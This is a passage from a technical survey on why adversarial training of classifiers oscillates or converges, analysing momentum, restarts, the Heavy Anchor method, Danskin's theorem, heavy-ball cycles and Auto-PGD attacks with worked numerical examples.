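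In the one-feature game μ is zero and L₂ is 1, so the theorem does not apply, but simultaneous heavy-ball still converges if the steps are small enough. If the attacker also has a penalty of 0.2, the game becomes strongly monotone, with eigenvalues 0.2 ± i, and plain descent-ascent converges for steps up to 0.38. The theorem would still require penalties about 14 times as strong.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but far from necessary, because the proof's bound uses only the size of the coupling, not its sign. In a zero-sum game, the two players' coupling terms cancel in the strong-monotonicity inequality, so even a very strong coupling leaves μ unchanged. The bound does not account for this cancellation.

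Nguyen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a Nash-Cournot game, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total supply rises. Twenty firms competed in seven markets, and the curvature μ (around 11) was several hundred times the coupling L₂ (around 0.03). The table gives average iteration counts over 1,000 simulations.

| Step size | No momentum | β = 0.5 |
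|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,668 | 1,826 |
| 0.01 | 2,032 | 1,007 |

Momentum halves the count, but doubling the step size without momentum nearly halves it too, as one would expect if β = 0.5 mainly doubles the effective step. The runs stopped when the firms' estimates agreed to within 0.00001, which doesn't measure distance from the equilibrium. A momentum of 0.5 is also far above the theorem's limit on β, which is below 0.024 because σ is at most 1/20 with 20 players. The simulation is therefore evidence that momentum can help well beyond the theorem's range when the coupling is very weak, but it has little bearing on games where rotation dominates.

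### Constant friction

A simpler test covers strong coupling too. Heavy-ball momentum approximates the motion of a weight under friction,

z″ + γz′ + F(z) = 0,

where primes denote derivatives in time and γ is the friction. If each update lasts a time √η, then γ = (1 − β)/√η, so raising β lowers the friction and cutting the step size raises it.

Near an equilibrium, an error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a ± ib obeys e″ + γe′ + (a ± ib)e = 0. On the border between stable and unstable motion, the weight circles at a constant distance with some angular speed ω. Substituting e = e^(iωt) gives two conditions, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part:

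a = ω² and b = γω (up to sign).

The first means that the inward pull is just enough to hold the weight on its circle. The second means that friction exactly cancels the sideways push from the rotation. Eliminating ω gives a = b²/γ² on the border, so the equilibrium is stable only if

a > b²/γ².

Equivalently, the friction γ must exceed b/√a. In the one-feature game, a = 0.1 and b = 0.995, so γ must be above 3.15. Without the ridge penalty, a is zero, so no amount of friction is enough.

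For the step size, the condition is η < a(1 − β)²/b². In the one-feature game with β = 0.9, this gives a bound of 0.00101, compared with the exact limit of 0.00106. At β = 0 the bound is about half the exact limit, because the moving-weight approximation is accurate only when β is close to 1.

### Fading friction

Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, published in 1983, raises the momentum towards 1 during the run. It achieves the best possible order of convergence for smooth convex minimisation. In continuous time its friction is 3/t, which tends to zero as t grows.

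The constant-friction test suggests why this fails in games. The friction 3/t falls below b/√a at t = 3√a/b, however weak the rotation. In the one-feature game this happens at t ≈ 0.95, or after about ten steps if η = 0.01. For eigenvalues 6 ± 1.5i, where the pull is four times as strong as the rotation, it happens at t ≈ 4.9. Such a run can approach the equilibrium at first and move away later.

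The test is only a heuristic because it treats the friction as fixed at each moment. *Bessel Function Analysis of Nesterov's ODE in N-Player Quadratic Games* (Paek, 2026) solves the equation exactly. Projecting the motion onto a left eigenvector of the game Jacobian gives a scalar equation for each eigenvalue λ, and the solutions are Bessel functions of √λ·t divided by t. If λ is real and positive, they oscillate and decay like t^(−3/2). If λ is complex or negative, one of the two basic solutions grows exponentially.

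Paek's theorem follows from this. If any eigenvalue lies off the non-negative real line, the distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially from almost every starting point. For a complex eigenvalue the growth rate is |Im √λ|, or

√[(√(a² + b²) − a)/2].

For eigenvalues 6 ± 1.5i, the error grows exponentially at rate 0.30, although plain gradient flow (gradient descent-ascent with infinitely small steps) converges there like e^(−6t). In the one-feature game the rate is 0.67, so the error doubles about once per unit of time until the attack budget limits it. For purely imaginary eigenvalues ±ib, as in bilinear games, the rate is √(|b|/2).

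In the other direction, Paek proves convergence if every eigenvalue is real and non-negative and the Jacobian is diagonalisable, meaning it has a full set of eigenvectors. The one-feature game meets both conditions only if the ridge penalty is above 2, ten times its value here.

Ochoa, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2025) proved in *On the Instability of Nesterov's ODE under Non-Conservative Vector Fields* that Nesterov's equation can be unstable even when the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian, which produces rotation, is arbitrarily small. Among other conditions, their theorem requires the symmetric part to have a repeated eigenvalue. This matters under Paek's criterion because any rotation between two directions of equal curvature makes the eigenvalues complex, whereas a weak rotation between directions with curvatures 1 and 2 leaves them real.

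These results concern quadratic games in continuous time and do not cover a run with constant β and η, which has constant friction and can be stable. But a schedule that raises β towards 1 without cutting η fast enough removes the friction that a game with rotation needs to be stable.

### Restarting the momentum

An obvious remedy is to restart from time to time, which restores the friction by resetting t in the coefficient 3/t to a small value. A restart usually sets the velocity to zero as well. In ordinary minimisation, restarts are a standard way to get fast convergence on strongly convex losses.

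In games, restarts must be timed more carefully. Ochoa and Poveda (2021), in *Momentum-Based Nash Set Seeking over Networks via Multi-Time Scale Hybrid Dynamic Inclusions*, give an example with 30 players, μ = 0.02 and L = 0.0214. The condition number is 1.07, so this is about as easy as a strongly monotone game can be, and plain gradient flow converges exponentially. Nesterov-style momentum diverges without restarts or when they are too far apart, but converges quickly when they are more frequent and coordinated.

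Let the clock run from T₀ to T before each restart, at a speed v of at most 1/2. For restarts that remove all velocity, Ochoa and Poveda's guaranteed rate needs

T² > T₀² + κ²/(2μ) and, roughly, T² < (1 − v)/[μ(κ² − 1)].

The first condition gives momentum enough time to make progress between restarts. The second stops the rotation from building up. In games whose pseudo-gradient is the gradient of a single function, only the first is necessary. Both conditions can hold only if κ²(κ² − 1) is below 2(1 − v), which requires κ to be below √2. For larger condition numbers, the theorem still guarantees convergence if restarts are frequent enough, but it doesn't guarantee a speed-up. Ochoa and Poveda found that momentum was faster outside this range in some simulations, and they leave open whether a small κ is necessary.

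The players also have to restart together. In a second game, where 30 players each restarted every 25 seconds on their own clocks, momentum was slower than plain gradient flow. Restarting the players at the same time made momentum faster again. This is easy to do in adversarial training because one program runs both players and can clear both velocities at the same step.

Restarts also help against noise. Ochoa and Poveda show that a small periodic error in the gradients can destabilise fading friction even in a game with no rotation. Li, Pavel and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Robust Accelerated Dynamics for Subnetwork Bilinear Zero-Sum Games with Distributed Restarting*, found the same weakness in a method where each player's gradient uses a forecast of where the opponent is heading. The forecast makes fading friction converge in bilinearly coupled zero-sum games with strictly convex costs,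 but the slightest disturbance can prevent convergence. With coordinated restarts, a small disturbance leaves only a small error. The one-feature game falls outside their assumptions because the attacker's cost is linear in δ.

### Heavy Anchor

Another repair reverses the sign of the momentum. Gadjov and Pavel (2021), in *On the exact convergence to Nash equilibrium in hypomonotone regimes*, add a second point r that trails behind the players and pulls them back:

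r′ = p(z − r)

z′ = −F(z) − k(z − r).

Here p is the speed at which r follows z, and k is the strength of the pull. The method is called Heavy Anchor because it resembles heavy-ball with momentum of the opposite sign.

For a monotone game with unconstrained choices and an equilibrium z*, it converges from every starting point for any positive p and k. The proof uses the energy

½‖z − z*‖² + (k/2p)‖r − z*‖²,

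which changes at the rate −(z − z*)·F(z) − k‖z − r‖². Monotonicity makes the first term at most zero. The second is negative unless z and r coincide, and they can stay together only where F is zero.

The argument does not require strong monotonicity, so it covers the one-feature game as long as δ stays within its budget. With p = k = 1, Heavy Anchor raises the error's decay rate in that game from 0.1 to 0.18 per unit of time. In the bilinear game f = xy, it raises the rate from zero to 0.13.

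This seems to conflict with the earlier result that negative momentum never converges on bilinear games with simultaneous updates. The difference lies in how far the anchor trails behind. With a step size η, the discrete version is

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) − ηk(z(t) − r(t))

r(t+1) = r(t) + ηp(z(t) − r(t)).

If p = 1/η, the anchor is always the previous point, and Heavy Anchor is exactly heavy-ball with β = −ηk. An anchor only one step behind gives too little damping to overcome the outward drift of simultaneous steps. If p and k stay fixed as η shrinks, the damping per unit of time stays the same while the drift disappears. With p = k = 1, simultaneous updates converge on the bilinear game for every η below 1, and at η = 0.5 they cut the error tenfold in about 66 steps. Heavy Anchor reduces to the optimistic method whenever p = k = 1/(2η), so at η = 0.5 these updates are the optimistic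 method with a step size of 0.25. Storing the anchor takes as much memory as storing a velocity.

Heavy Anchor can also handle some hypomonotone games, where F may push two points apart but only up to a fixed strength, provided p and k lie in certain ranges. For example, if the eigenvalues are −0.1 ± i, k must be between 0.1 and 10.1 and p must be small enough. However, the method can also stabilise false equilibria, so the check with fresh attacks is still necessary. No single design suits every game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) constructed pairs of games with finitely many moves in which any rule that learns the mixed equilibrium of one game cannot learn that of the other.

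The convergence proof for Heavy Anchor covers only games without constraints. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Nedić, 2025) adds constraints to a related method, which extrapolates gradients, as the optimistic method does, and projects each player back into its allowed set. The paper proves that in monotone games with bounded sets, a standard measure of distance from equilibrium falls almost as fast as 1/√t after t steps. This result would cover the one-feature game, including its budget, if the defender's weight were also bounded.

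### Measuring the players on different scales

General-sum games often fail to be monotone only because the players' losses or variables have different scales. A margin and a cross-entropy, for example, have no natural common unit. In *Small-Gain Nash*, Sharma (2025) therefore gives each player a positive weight and measures distances with those weights. Suppose player i has curvature of at least μᵢ in its own variables, and its gradient changes by at most L_ij per unit of movement by player j. If the curvatures μᵢ are large enough relative to the couplings L_ij, some choice of weights makes F strongly monotone in the weighted distance.

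For two players, the best weights balance the two couplings, and Sharma's matrix condition reduces to

μ₁μ₂ > L₁₂L₂₁.

Multiplying one player's loss by a constant changes both sides of the test by the same factor, so the test does not depend on the scale of either loss. When the players have equal curvatures and equal couplings, the test requires only that the curvature exceed the coupling, while the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues requires 2.8 times as much curvature as coupling.

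In a game with Jacobian [[1, 8], [−0.1, 1]], the defender's gradient responds strongly to the attacker, but the attacker's hardly responds to the defender. F is not monotone under ordinary distances, but the game still passes the test because the product of the coupling strengths, 0.8, is less than the product of the curvatures, 1. The suitable weights count the attacker's squared distances 80 times as heavily as the defender's.

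The test also gives a safe step size for plain gradient descent-ascent, 2m/ℓ², where m and ℓ are the strong-monotonicity and Lipschitz constants in the new distance. The guarantee allows for projection, so it can include an attack budget. In this example the safe step is 0.12, while the true limit is 1.11.

Like the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it ignores the sign of the coupling. The one-feature game fails it because the attacker has no curvature. With a penalty of 0.2 on both players, the game still fails because 0.04 is less than 1, even though it is strongly monotone in ordinary distances. Both tests are therefore worth trying.

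Sharma's guarantee does not directly cover momentum, but any game that meets its condition has only eigenvalues with positive real parts. For every β between −1 and 1, heavy-ball with simultaneous updates therefore converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points if the step is small enough. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.89i, and raising β from 0 to 0.9 lowers the largest stable step from 1.11 to 0.013.

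## When the attack is recomputed at every training step

Most adversarial training computes a new attack for every minibatch. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* notes that adversarial training generally updates the weights by gradient descent with momentum, as ordinary training does, although its gradients are larger and vary more. If each attack finds the true maximum, the defender is minimising the worst-case loss Φ. Any oscillation must then come from the shape of Φ, the size and number of weight updates per attack, minibatch noise, or the momentum itself.

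### Danskin's theorem

To descend on Φ, the training program needs the gradient of a maximum, and the perturbation that attains the maximum changes with the weights. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s removes most of this difficulty. Let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum at weights θ. If the set S of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, and the loss and its gradient in θ are continuous, then moving the weights in a direction d changes Φ at the rate

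max over δ in S*(θ) of d · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the gradient treats δ as fixed.

If only one perturbation attains the maximum, the gradient of Φ is simply the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. In the one-feature game with ρ = 1, the worst-case loss is

Φ(w) = w²/2 − 0.2w + 0.5|w|.

At w = 0.4 the worst perturbation is δ = −0.5. The slope of f there is w − 0.2 − δ = 0.7, which is also the slope of Φ.

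*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that PGD rarely finds the exact maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to real training, although the method works well in practice. Mądry and colleagues argue in partial defence that if the attack finds the maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, the defender gets the right gradient for an attacker restricted to that set.

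The harm from a weak attack depends on how weak it is. Suppose the attack in the one-feature game reaches only 0.1 in either direction, instead of 0.5. The defender then settles at w = 0.1, where its slope against δ = −0.1 is zero. But the true slope of Φ there is 0.4, so the defender should keep moving. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of this failure, in which a suboptimal attack gives a zero direction and training stops making progress. An attack that reaches at least 0.2 leads to the correct answer, w = 0, even if it falls short of the full 0.5.

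### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also concluded from Danskin's theorem that, for any perturbation that attains the maximum, the negative gradient of the loss is a descent direction for Φ unless it is zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The theorem takes the largest directional derivative of the loss over all the tied perturbations, so a step that lowers the loss against one may still increase Φ by raising the loss against another.

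The simplest counterexample is the loss xδ with δ between −1 and 1, for which Φ = |x|. At x = 0, every δ gives the same loss. If the attack picks δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the defender decreases x and Φ rises. This example is a little unfair because x = 0 already minimizes Φ, so any step raises it.

The corollary can also fail at a point where Φ can still be lowered. Suppose the one-feature classifier has a second weight v, on a robust feature, and the slope of Φ in v is −0.4, so raising v lowers Φ. Let w be 0, so that all perturbations of the non-robust feature give the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 0.5, the gradient step raises v by 0.4η and w by 0.7η. The change in v lowers Φ by about 0.16η, but the change in w raises it by 0.3 × 0.7η = 0.21η. Φ therefore rises, and because it is convex in the weights, it does so at any learning rate.

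Latorre and colleagues propose a correction called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as computing several attacks on the same training example and combining their gradients with non-negative weights that add up to 1. DDi uses the weights that make the combined gradient shortest, and the negative of that gradient is the direction of steepest descent. In the example, DDi gives weight 0.7 to δ = −0.5 and weight 0.3 to δ = 0.5. The weighted gradients in w cancel, so only v changes and Φ falls. The weighted average of the two perturbations is −0.2, which is the attacker's equilibrium choice.

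Exact ties are rare in a real network, but near-ties are similarly harmful because the gradient is then a descent direction only for very short steps. Near-ties seem to be common. Volkan Cevher, a co-author of both the DDi paper and Robey et al., presented a test in which attacks on the same image from different random starts produced perturbations that were far apart but had losses clustered around one high value.

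DDi has brought modest practical gains so far. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that it made training more stable and raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation. Ordinary PGD training still performs better for the more common networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why.

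Ties may do little damage partly because a step can raise Φ and still bring the weights closer to the minimum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are convex in the weights, where the gradient at any maximising perturbation is a subgradient of Φ (the slope of a plane that touches Φ from below). A short enough step against a subgradient always reduces the distance to the minimum. In the two-weight example, each step moves v towards its best value by an amount proportional to η, while the error in w adds only a term in η² to the squared distance. Keeping steps short therefore matters more than which of the tied perturbations is used.

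### Full replies and small steps

The one-feature game with ρ = 1 shows the effect of step length. The defender's best reply to a fixed perturbation δ is w = 0.2 + δ. Suppose the players take turns, each making its best reply to the other's latest choice. At w = 0.7, the attacker picks δ = −0.5, and the defender replies with w = −0.3. The attacker then switches to δ = 0.5, and the defender returns to w = 0.7. The players repeat this cycle forever, and w never approaches 0.

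Gradient steps on Φ behave differently. Because the loss has curvature 1 in w, a step of size η moves the defender a fraction η of the way to its best reply:

w(t+1) = (1 − η)w(t) + η(0.2 + δ(t)), with δ(t) = −0.5 if w(t) > 0 and 0.5 if w(t) < 0.

The full reply is the case η = 1. For smaller η, w first moves towards zero and then jumps back and forth across it. The slope of Φ is 0.3 just to the right of zero and −0.7 just to the left, so a step can overshoot to −0.3η at most from the right and to 0.7η at most from the left. Once w is between these two values, it stays in that band, which has width η. The worst-case loss in the band is at most about 0.21η above its minimum.

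The chatter continues as long as η is constant, because Φ has a corner at w = 0 and its slope there never gets small. When η is small, w is positive about 70% of the time, so the average perturbation is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2. This average equals the equilibrium perturbation, although each individual attack is either −0.5 or 0.5.

Momentum changes the width of the band. Near zero, the slope of Φ is nearly constant on each side. If we treat it as exactly constant on each side, the width is η times a number that depends only on β and on how the run arrives there. For β = 0.9, one repeating pattern is 0.8η wide and another is 2.8η wide. The table compares them with plain gradient descent.

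| Momentum β | Step size | Effective step | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | η | η | η |
| 0.9 | η | 10η | 0.8η or 2.8η in the two patterns |
| 0 | 10η | 10η | 10η |

At the same η, then, momentum can make the band almost three times as wide. At the same effective step, it makes the band much narrower, because the pushes from the two sides of the corner largely cancel, as they do across the floor of a valley. Raising β is therefore a better way to lengthen the effective step here than raising η, which was the better way in the rotating game. But momentum cannot remove the chatter. As β approaches 1, friction removes less energy, while each crossing of zero can still add some, because the step that crosses uses the slope from the side it started on. The balance between these two effects limits the width to about three quarters of the effective step.

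Shrinking η stops this kind of oscillation. The band narrows to nothing as η goes to zero, and w reaches the minimum as long as η shrinks slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. With η = 1/t and no momentum, w is the average of all the defender's best replies so far. These replies are 0.7 and −0.3, in a ratio of 3 to 7, so they average to zero.

Step-size decay also reduces the oscillation caused by minibatch noise. Decay does not help if the defender trains to convergence against each attack, because it then reaches its full best response whatever the learning rate.

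### Retraining fully after each attack

Balcan and colleagues studied this last arrangement in their linear game, where the features are independent given the label and the attacker can shift each one by up to ε. In each round, the attacker makes the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the perturbed data.

They prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next.

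1. The worst perturbation shifts the feature by ε towards the other class. Since ε is larger than the feature's mean, the shifted mean points to the wrong class.
2. Suppose the defender's new weight were still positive. The hinge loss is convex and the features are independent, so replacing the feature by its mean cannot raise the average loss.
3. With the mean on the wrong side, a positive weight only adds to the loss. Setting it to zero would not raise the hinge loss and would lower the ridge penalty, so a positive weight cannot be the best reply.

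The new weight is therefore negative or zero, so it differs from the old weight by at least the old weight's magnitude. This means the classifier can converge only if its weights on non-robust features shrink to zero.

Balcan and colleagues then describe data for which they do not. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, and many weak features each carry a little information, with means below half the budget. With enough weak features and a large enough ridge penalty, the classifier puts a substantial share of its weight on the weak features in every round. Even after the attack, these features together predict the label better than the strong one, but with the opposite sign, and the next attack reverses them again.

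Yet the game has a pure equilibrium. At equilibrium, as in the one-feature game, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero, but shifts each robust feature by the full ε. The hinge loss is not concave in the perturbation, so the usual existence theorems for convex-concave games do not apply, and Balcan and colleagues construct the equilibrium directly. The equilibrium classifier is unique, because the classifiers from any two equilibria would both be best replies to the same perturbation, and the ridge penalty allows only one best reply.

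The defender can also reach this classifier by minimising Φ, because the worst perturbation for a linear model has a simple formula that the defender can substitute into the loss. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it also gives non-robust features zero weight.

Their first experiment used one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak features with mean 0.01. The attack budget was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier that was right on 100% of clean test examples and 0% of attacked ones. Minimising Φ directly gave 70% accuracy on both, the most that the strong feature allows.

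The second experiment used linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 8,000 training images and five weight updates per round. With an attack budget of 64/255 per pixel, alternating training reached about 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for direct minimisation. The weights in alternating training also kept changing almost three times as much from round to round. At 96/255, accuracy under attack was zero for alternating training and about 50% for direct minimisation. At 128/255, both methods failed completely.

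Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of weight updates per round. With a single update, the two methods were about equally robust. A second update lowered the robustness of alternating training by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. Danskin's theorem predicts this result, though they call it surprising. A single gradient step at the worst perturbation is a gradient step on Φ, so the two methods coincide when there is one update per attack. With more updates, the later ones use an attack computed for earlier weights.

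In the one-feature game, k updates against the same perturbation move the defender a fraction 1 − (1 − η)^k of the way to its best reply, and the width of the band equals this fraction. For η = 0.1, the width grows from 0.1 with one update per attack to 0.41 with five.

Papailiopoulos and co-authors (2019) found a similar contrast for data that a linear classifier can separate. If the defender fully refits the model in each round, adversarial training may need exponentially many rounds to find a classifier with a large margin, but it needs only polynomially many with gradient steps.

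Standard adversarial training makes one weight update per attack, so the non-convergence theorem has little bearing on it. The more likely problem is chatter whose size depends on the learning rate. The theorem is more relevant when one collects a large set of attacks, retrains the model until its loss stops falling, and then collects attacks again.

### Cycles with only one player

Even if Φ has no corners and every attack is exact, heavy-ball momentum can keep the defender from converging. Lessard, Recht and Packard gave an example in 2016 that one can check by hand. The loss has a single variable x, and its slope is

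- 25x for x below 1,
- x + 24 for x between 1 and 2,
- 25x − 24 for x above 2.

The minimum is at x = 0, and the curvature is always 1 or 25, so κ = 25. For quadratic losses with these constants, the best settings are η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, which remove a third of the error at each step in the long run. On this loss, a run whose first two points are near 0.65 and −1.80 moves to 2.12, returns to 0.65, and repeats these three points forever. The curvature is lower between 1 and 2, so the slope at 2.12 is too small to balance the momentum.

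Goujaud and colleagues worked out which settings allow such cycles in general. Consider K points equally spaced around a circle, and let c = cos(2π/K). For some loss with smoothness L and strong convexity μ, heavy-ball visits these points in order forever if

(μη)² − 2[β − c + (1 − βc)/κ]μη + 2(1 − c)(1 + β² − 2βc)/κ ≤ 0.

The loss is gently curved around each point of the cycle and steep in the middle. A run that starts close to the cycle converges to it, so small errors in the gradient do not break the cycle. Requiring a smoother loss does not rule out cycling, because cycles also exist on losses whose curvature changes arbitrarily slowly.

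For safe settings there is an older result. Ghadimi, Feyzmahdavian and Johansson proved in 2015 that heavy-ball with β of at least zero converges from every starting point, on every loss in this class, under a condition that simplifies to

η < 2(1 − β²)/(L − βμ), with η also below 2/L.

When κ is large, this is almost the same as keeping the effective step η/(1 − β) below 2(1 + β)/L. For quadratic losses, it is enough to keep η itself below 2(1 + β)/L. The table shows the difference for κ = 100, with step sizes in units of 1/L.

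| Momentum β | Converges on all quadratics below | Can cycle on some loss from | Proven safe below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 3.98 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With β = 0.9, heavy-ball can cycle at a step size only a fifth of the quadratic limit. Goujaud and colleagues report a numerical search that found convergence proofs for nearly all settings between the proven range and the cycling range.

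Avoiding cycles limits how much heavy-ball momentum can speed up convergence. Among the settings proven to converge, the best are about four times as fast as plain gradient descent on quadratics when κ is large. Goujaud and colleagues proved that no setting that avoids the circular cycles can be more than about 17 times as fast as gradient descent, whereas full acceleration would gain a factor of √κ. This bound rules out full acceleration only when κ is above about 280, but cycles occur at much smaller values, as in the example with κ = 25.

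In October 2026 Fotopoulos and colleagues extended the result to losses of one variable. They took a cycle around a circle, rotated it by a suitable angle and projected it onto a line, then proved that the slopes the projected cycle requires still fit a loss with the same L and μ. Every setting that allows a cycle around a circle therefore also allows one along a line. They also found cycles that visit the points of a circle in the order of a five-pointed star, at settings where the inequality above predicts no cycles. They checked the main arguments in the proof assistant Lean.

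These results assume a finite L, which the worst-case loss does not have at a corner. A training run can therefore show both chatter at a corner and heavy-ball cycles. The chatter shrinks in proportion to η. A heavy-ball cycle stays roughly the same size as η falls, then disappears once the values of η and β no longer allow it. For any fixed β below 1, a small enough η is in the safe range, so step-size decay eventually removes these cycles as well. Lowering β at the same η also helps.

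### Momentum inside the attack

The attack is also a gradient method, and it can oscillate for similar reasons. PGD moves each pixel by a fixed amount at each step, so if the value that maximizes the loss is strictly inside the budget, the pixel jumps back and forth across it. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, each jump is a quarter of the budget.

Such an attack must end in a fixed perturbation or an exact cycle. With a fixed step, each pixel value is always a whole number of steps from its starting value or from an edge of its allowed range, so it can take only finitely many values. The image therefore has finitely many possible perturbations, and one must eventually recur. Because each perturbation determines the next, everything after that repeats. This argument does not establish how soon the repetition begins. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to perturb,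 so a cycle could be far longer than any practical attack.

Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD in 2020 to make attacks less dependent on a well-chosen step size. They observed that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few iterations for all but very small steps, and that very small steps do not give better results. This plateau could come from cycling or from a perturbation that has stopped changing, and comparing successive perturbations would distinguish the two.

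Auto-PGD changes both the direction and the length of the steps. With P for the operation that pulls a perturbation back into the budget, its update is

u(k+1) = P(δ(k) + η(k) · sign ∇L(δ(k)))

δ(k+1) = P(δ(k) + 0.75(u(k+1) − δ(k)) + 0.25(δ(k) − δ(k−1))).

Away from the edges of the perturbation budget, this is heavy-ball momentum with β = 0.25 and a step of 0.75η, so the effective step is exactly η. For a pixel that alternates between two values, momentum reduces the jump between them from η to 0.6η.

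The step-size rule does more. The step starts at twice the budget, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. In an attack of 100 iterations, the rule checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check raised the loss.
- Neither the step size nor the best loss found so far has changed since the last check.

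After halving, the attack restarts from the best perturbation found so far. The first condition is suited to detecting oscillation, because an attack that alternates between two perturbations raises the loss on at most half of its iterations.

Momentum in an attack does not always damp oscillation. In 2018, Dong and colleagues proposed an attack that adds up past gradients and moves each pixel by the sign of the total, mainly to find perturbations that also fool other models. Each pixel moves by the full step however small the total is, and past gradients never fade under the default setting, so a pixel can keep swinging several steps to either side of the value that most increases the loss.

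Oscillation within a recomputed attack ends with the minibatch, so it cannot build up from one weight update to the next. It does weaken the perturbation, especially if the program uses the last one computed instead of the best one. If the attacks are consistently too weak, the defender settles in the wrong place, as it did at w = 0.1 when the attack reached only 0.1, and lowering the defender's learning rate does not correct that error.

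## Whether the conditions hold for neural networks

The fastest convergence rates proved so far assume that the loss is strongly convex in the defender's variables, strongly concave in the attacker's and smooth in both, and that both sets of variables are unconstrained. Adversarial training of a neural network meets none of these conditions exactly. Some of the violations only invalidate the proof, while others also change how training behaves.

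### Curvature in the weights

The worst-case loss is not strongly convex over the whole space of weights. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, and so leaves the worst-case loss unchanged. Any minimum where the two units have different weights therefore has a copy elsewhere, but a strongly convex function has only one minimum. Adding weight decay (a ridge penalty on the weights) does not change this, because the swap preserves the sum of the squared weights.

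The local theorems need positive curvature only at the equilibrium, but even this is doubtful for neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, and the same holds for any other positive factor. The loss is constant along the resulting curve of weights, so at any minimum the curvature along it is zero. Weight decay of strength ρ adds a penalty that is smallest at one point on the curve, where it gives a curvature of 2ρ, or 0.001 for the common setting ρ = 0.0005. Symmetries that hold only approximately can flatten further directions, and *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to explain eigenvalues close to zero.

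Most published measurements are of the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights) rather than the smallest. Researchers usually compute this Hessian with the perturbed examples held fixed, so it is the defender's own block of the game Jacobian, which is the right quantity for a persistent attacker.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, estimated the top 20 eigenvalues for 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found that they grew with the attack budget. Shifting the trained weights in a random direction did not change the error under attack, but shifting them along the top eigenvector raised it sharply. The loss surface is therefore steep in a few directions and almost flat in a typical one.

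In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2024) tracked the top eigenvalues through 200 epochs of adversarial training with β = 0.9. The learning rate η started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. The eigenvalues stayed small until the first drop, then rose about fourfold over the next 50 epochs. After the second drop they kept rising, whereas in ordinary training they fell almost to zero. Xu and Zhang relate the rise to the stability limit for heavy-ball minimisation, which caps the curvature at 2(1 + β)/η. The cap is 38, 380 and 3,800 for the three learning rates, so each drop lets the weights settle in sharper regions.

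In November 2026, Feng and Paudice reported a different pattern in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer, using full-batch gradient descent without momentum. The top eigenvalue first rose, then oscillated with a downward trend, well below the cap of 2/η that it usually hovers around in ordinary training. This does not directly contradict Xu and Zhang's result, because the two experiments differ in momentum, minibatch noise and learning-rate schedule. Xu and Zhang saw the rise only after cutting the learning rate, which Feng and Paudice kept constant.

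However, strong convexity depends on the smallest eigenvalue, which does not rise just because the largest one falls. Feng and Paudice also analyse a model with two weights, x and y, whose loss depends on (x + δ)y. Under attack, gradient descent ends at a point where the largest eigenvalue is tiny. But every point with y = 0 is a minimum, so the curvature along x is exactly zero.

If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0005 and the largest is at its cap of 38, the condition number κ is 76,000. Simultaneous negative momentum then needs on the order of κ^1.5 steps, or about 20 million. A run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with minibatches of 128 images takes about 78,000 steps. So even if the strongly monotone theory applied here, its worst-case rate would guarantee very little progress within a normal run.

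### Curvature in the perturbation

The theorems require the loss to curve downward in every direction of the attacker's perturbation δ, but for neural networks the curvature tends to have the opposite sign. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input, so within each piece the class scores are linear in δ. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, and a convex function of linear functions is convex, so within each piece the loss curves upward in δ or not at all.

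Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels, and p the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the loss's upward curvature is p(1 − p)‖g‖² along g and zero in every perpendicular direction. With ten classes, at most nine directions have any curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the loss has zero curvature in at least 3,063 directions.

Downward curvature can come only from the boundaries between the pieces or, in networks with smooth activations, from the curvature of the scores. The attacker in the one-feature game has no curvature of its own, and in this respect it is a reasonable model of a real attacker.

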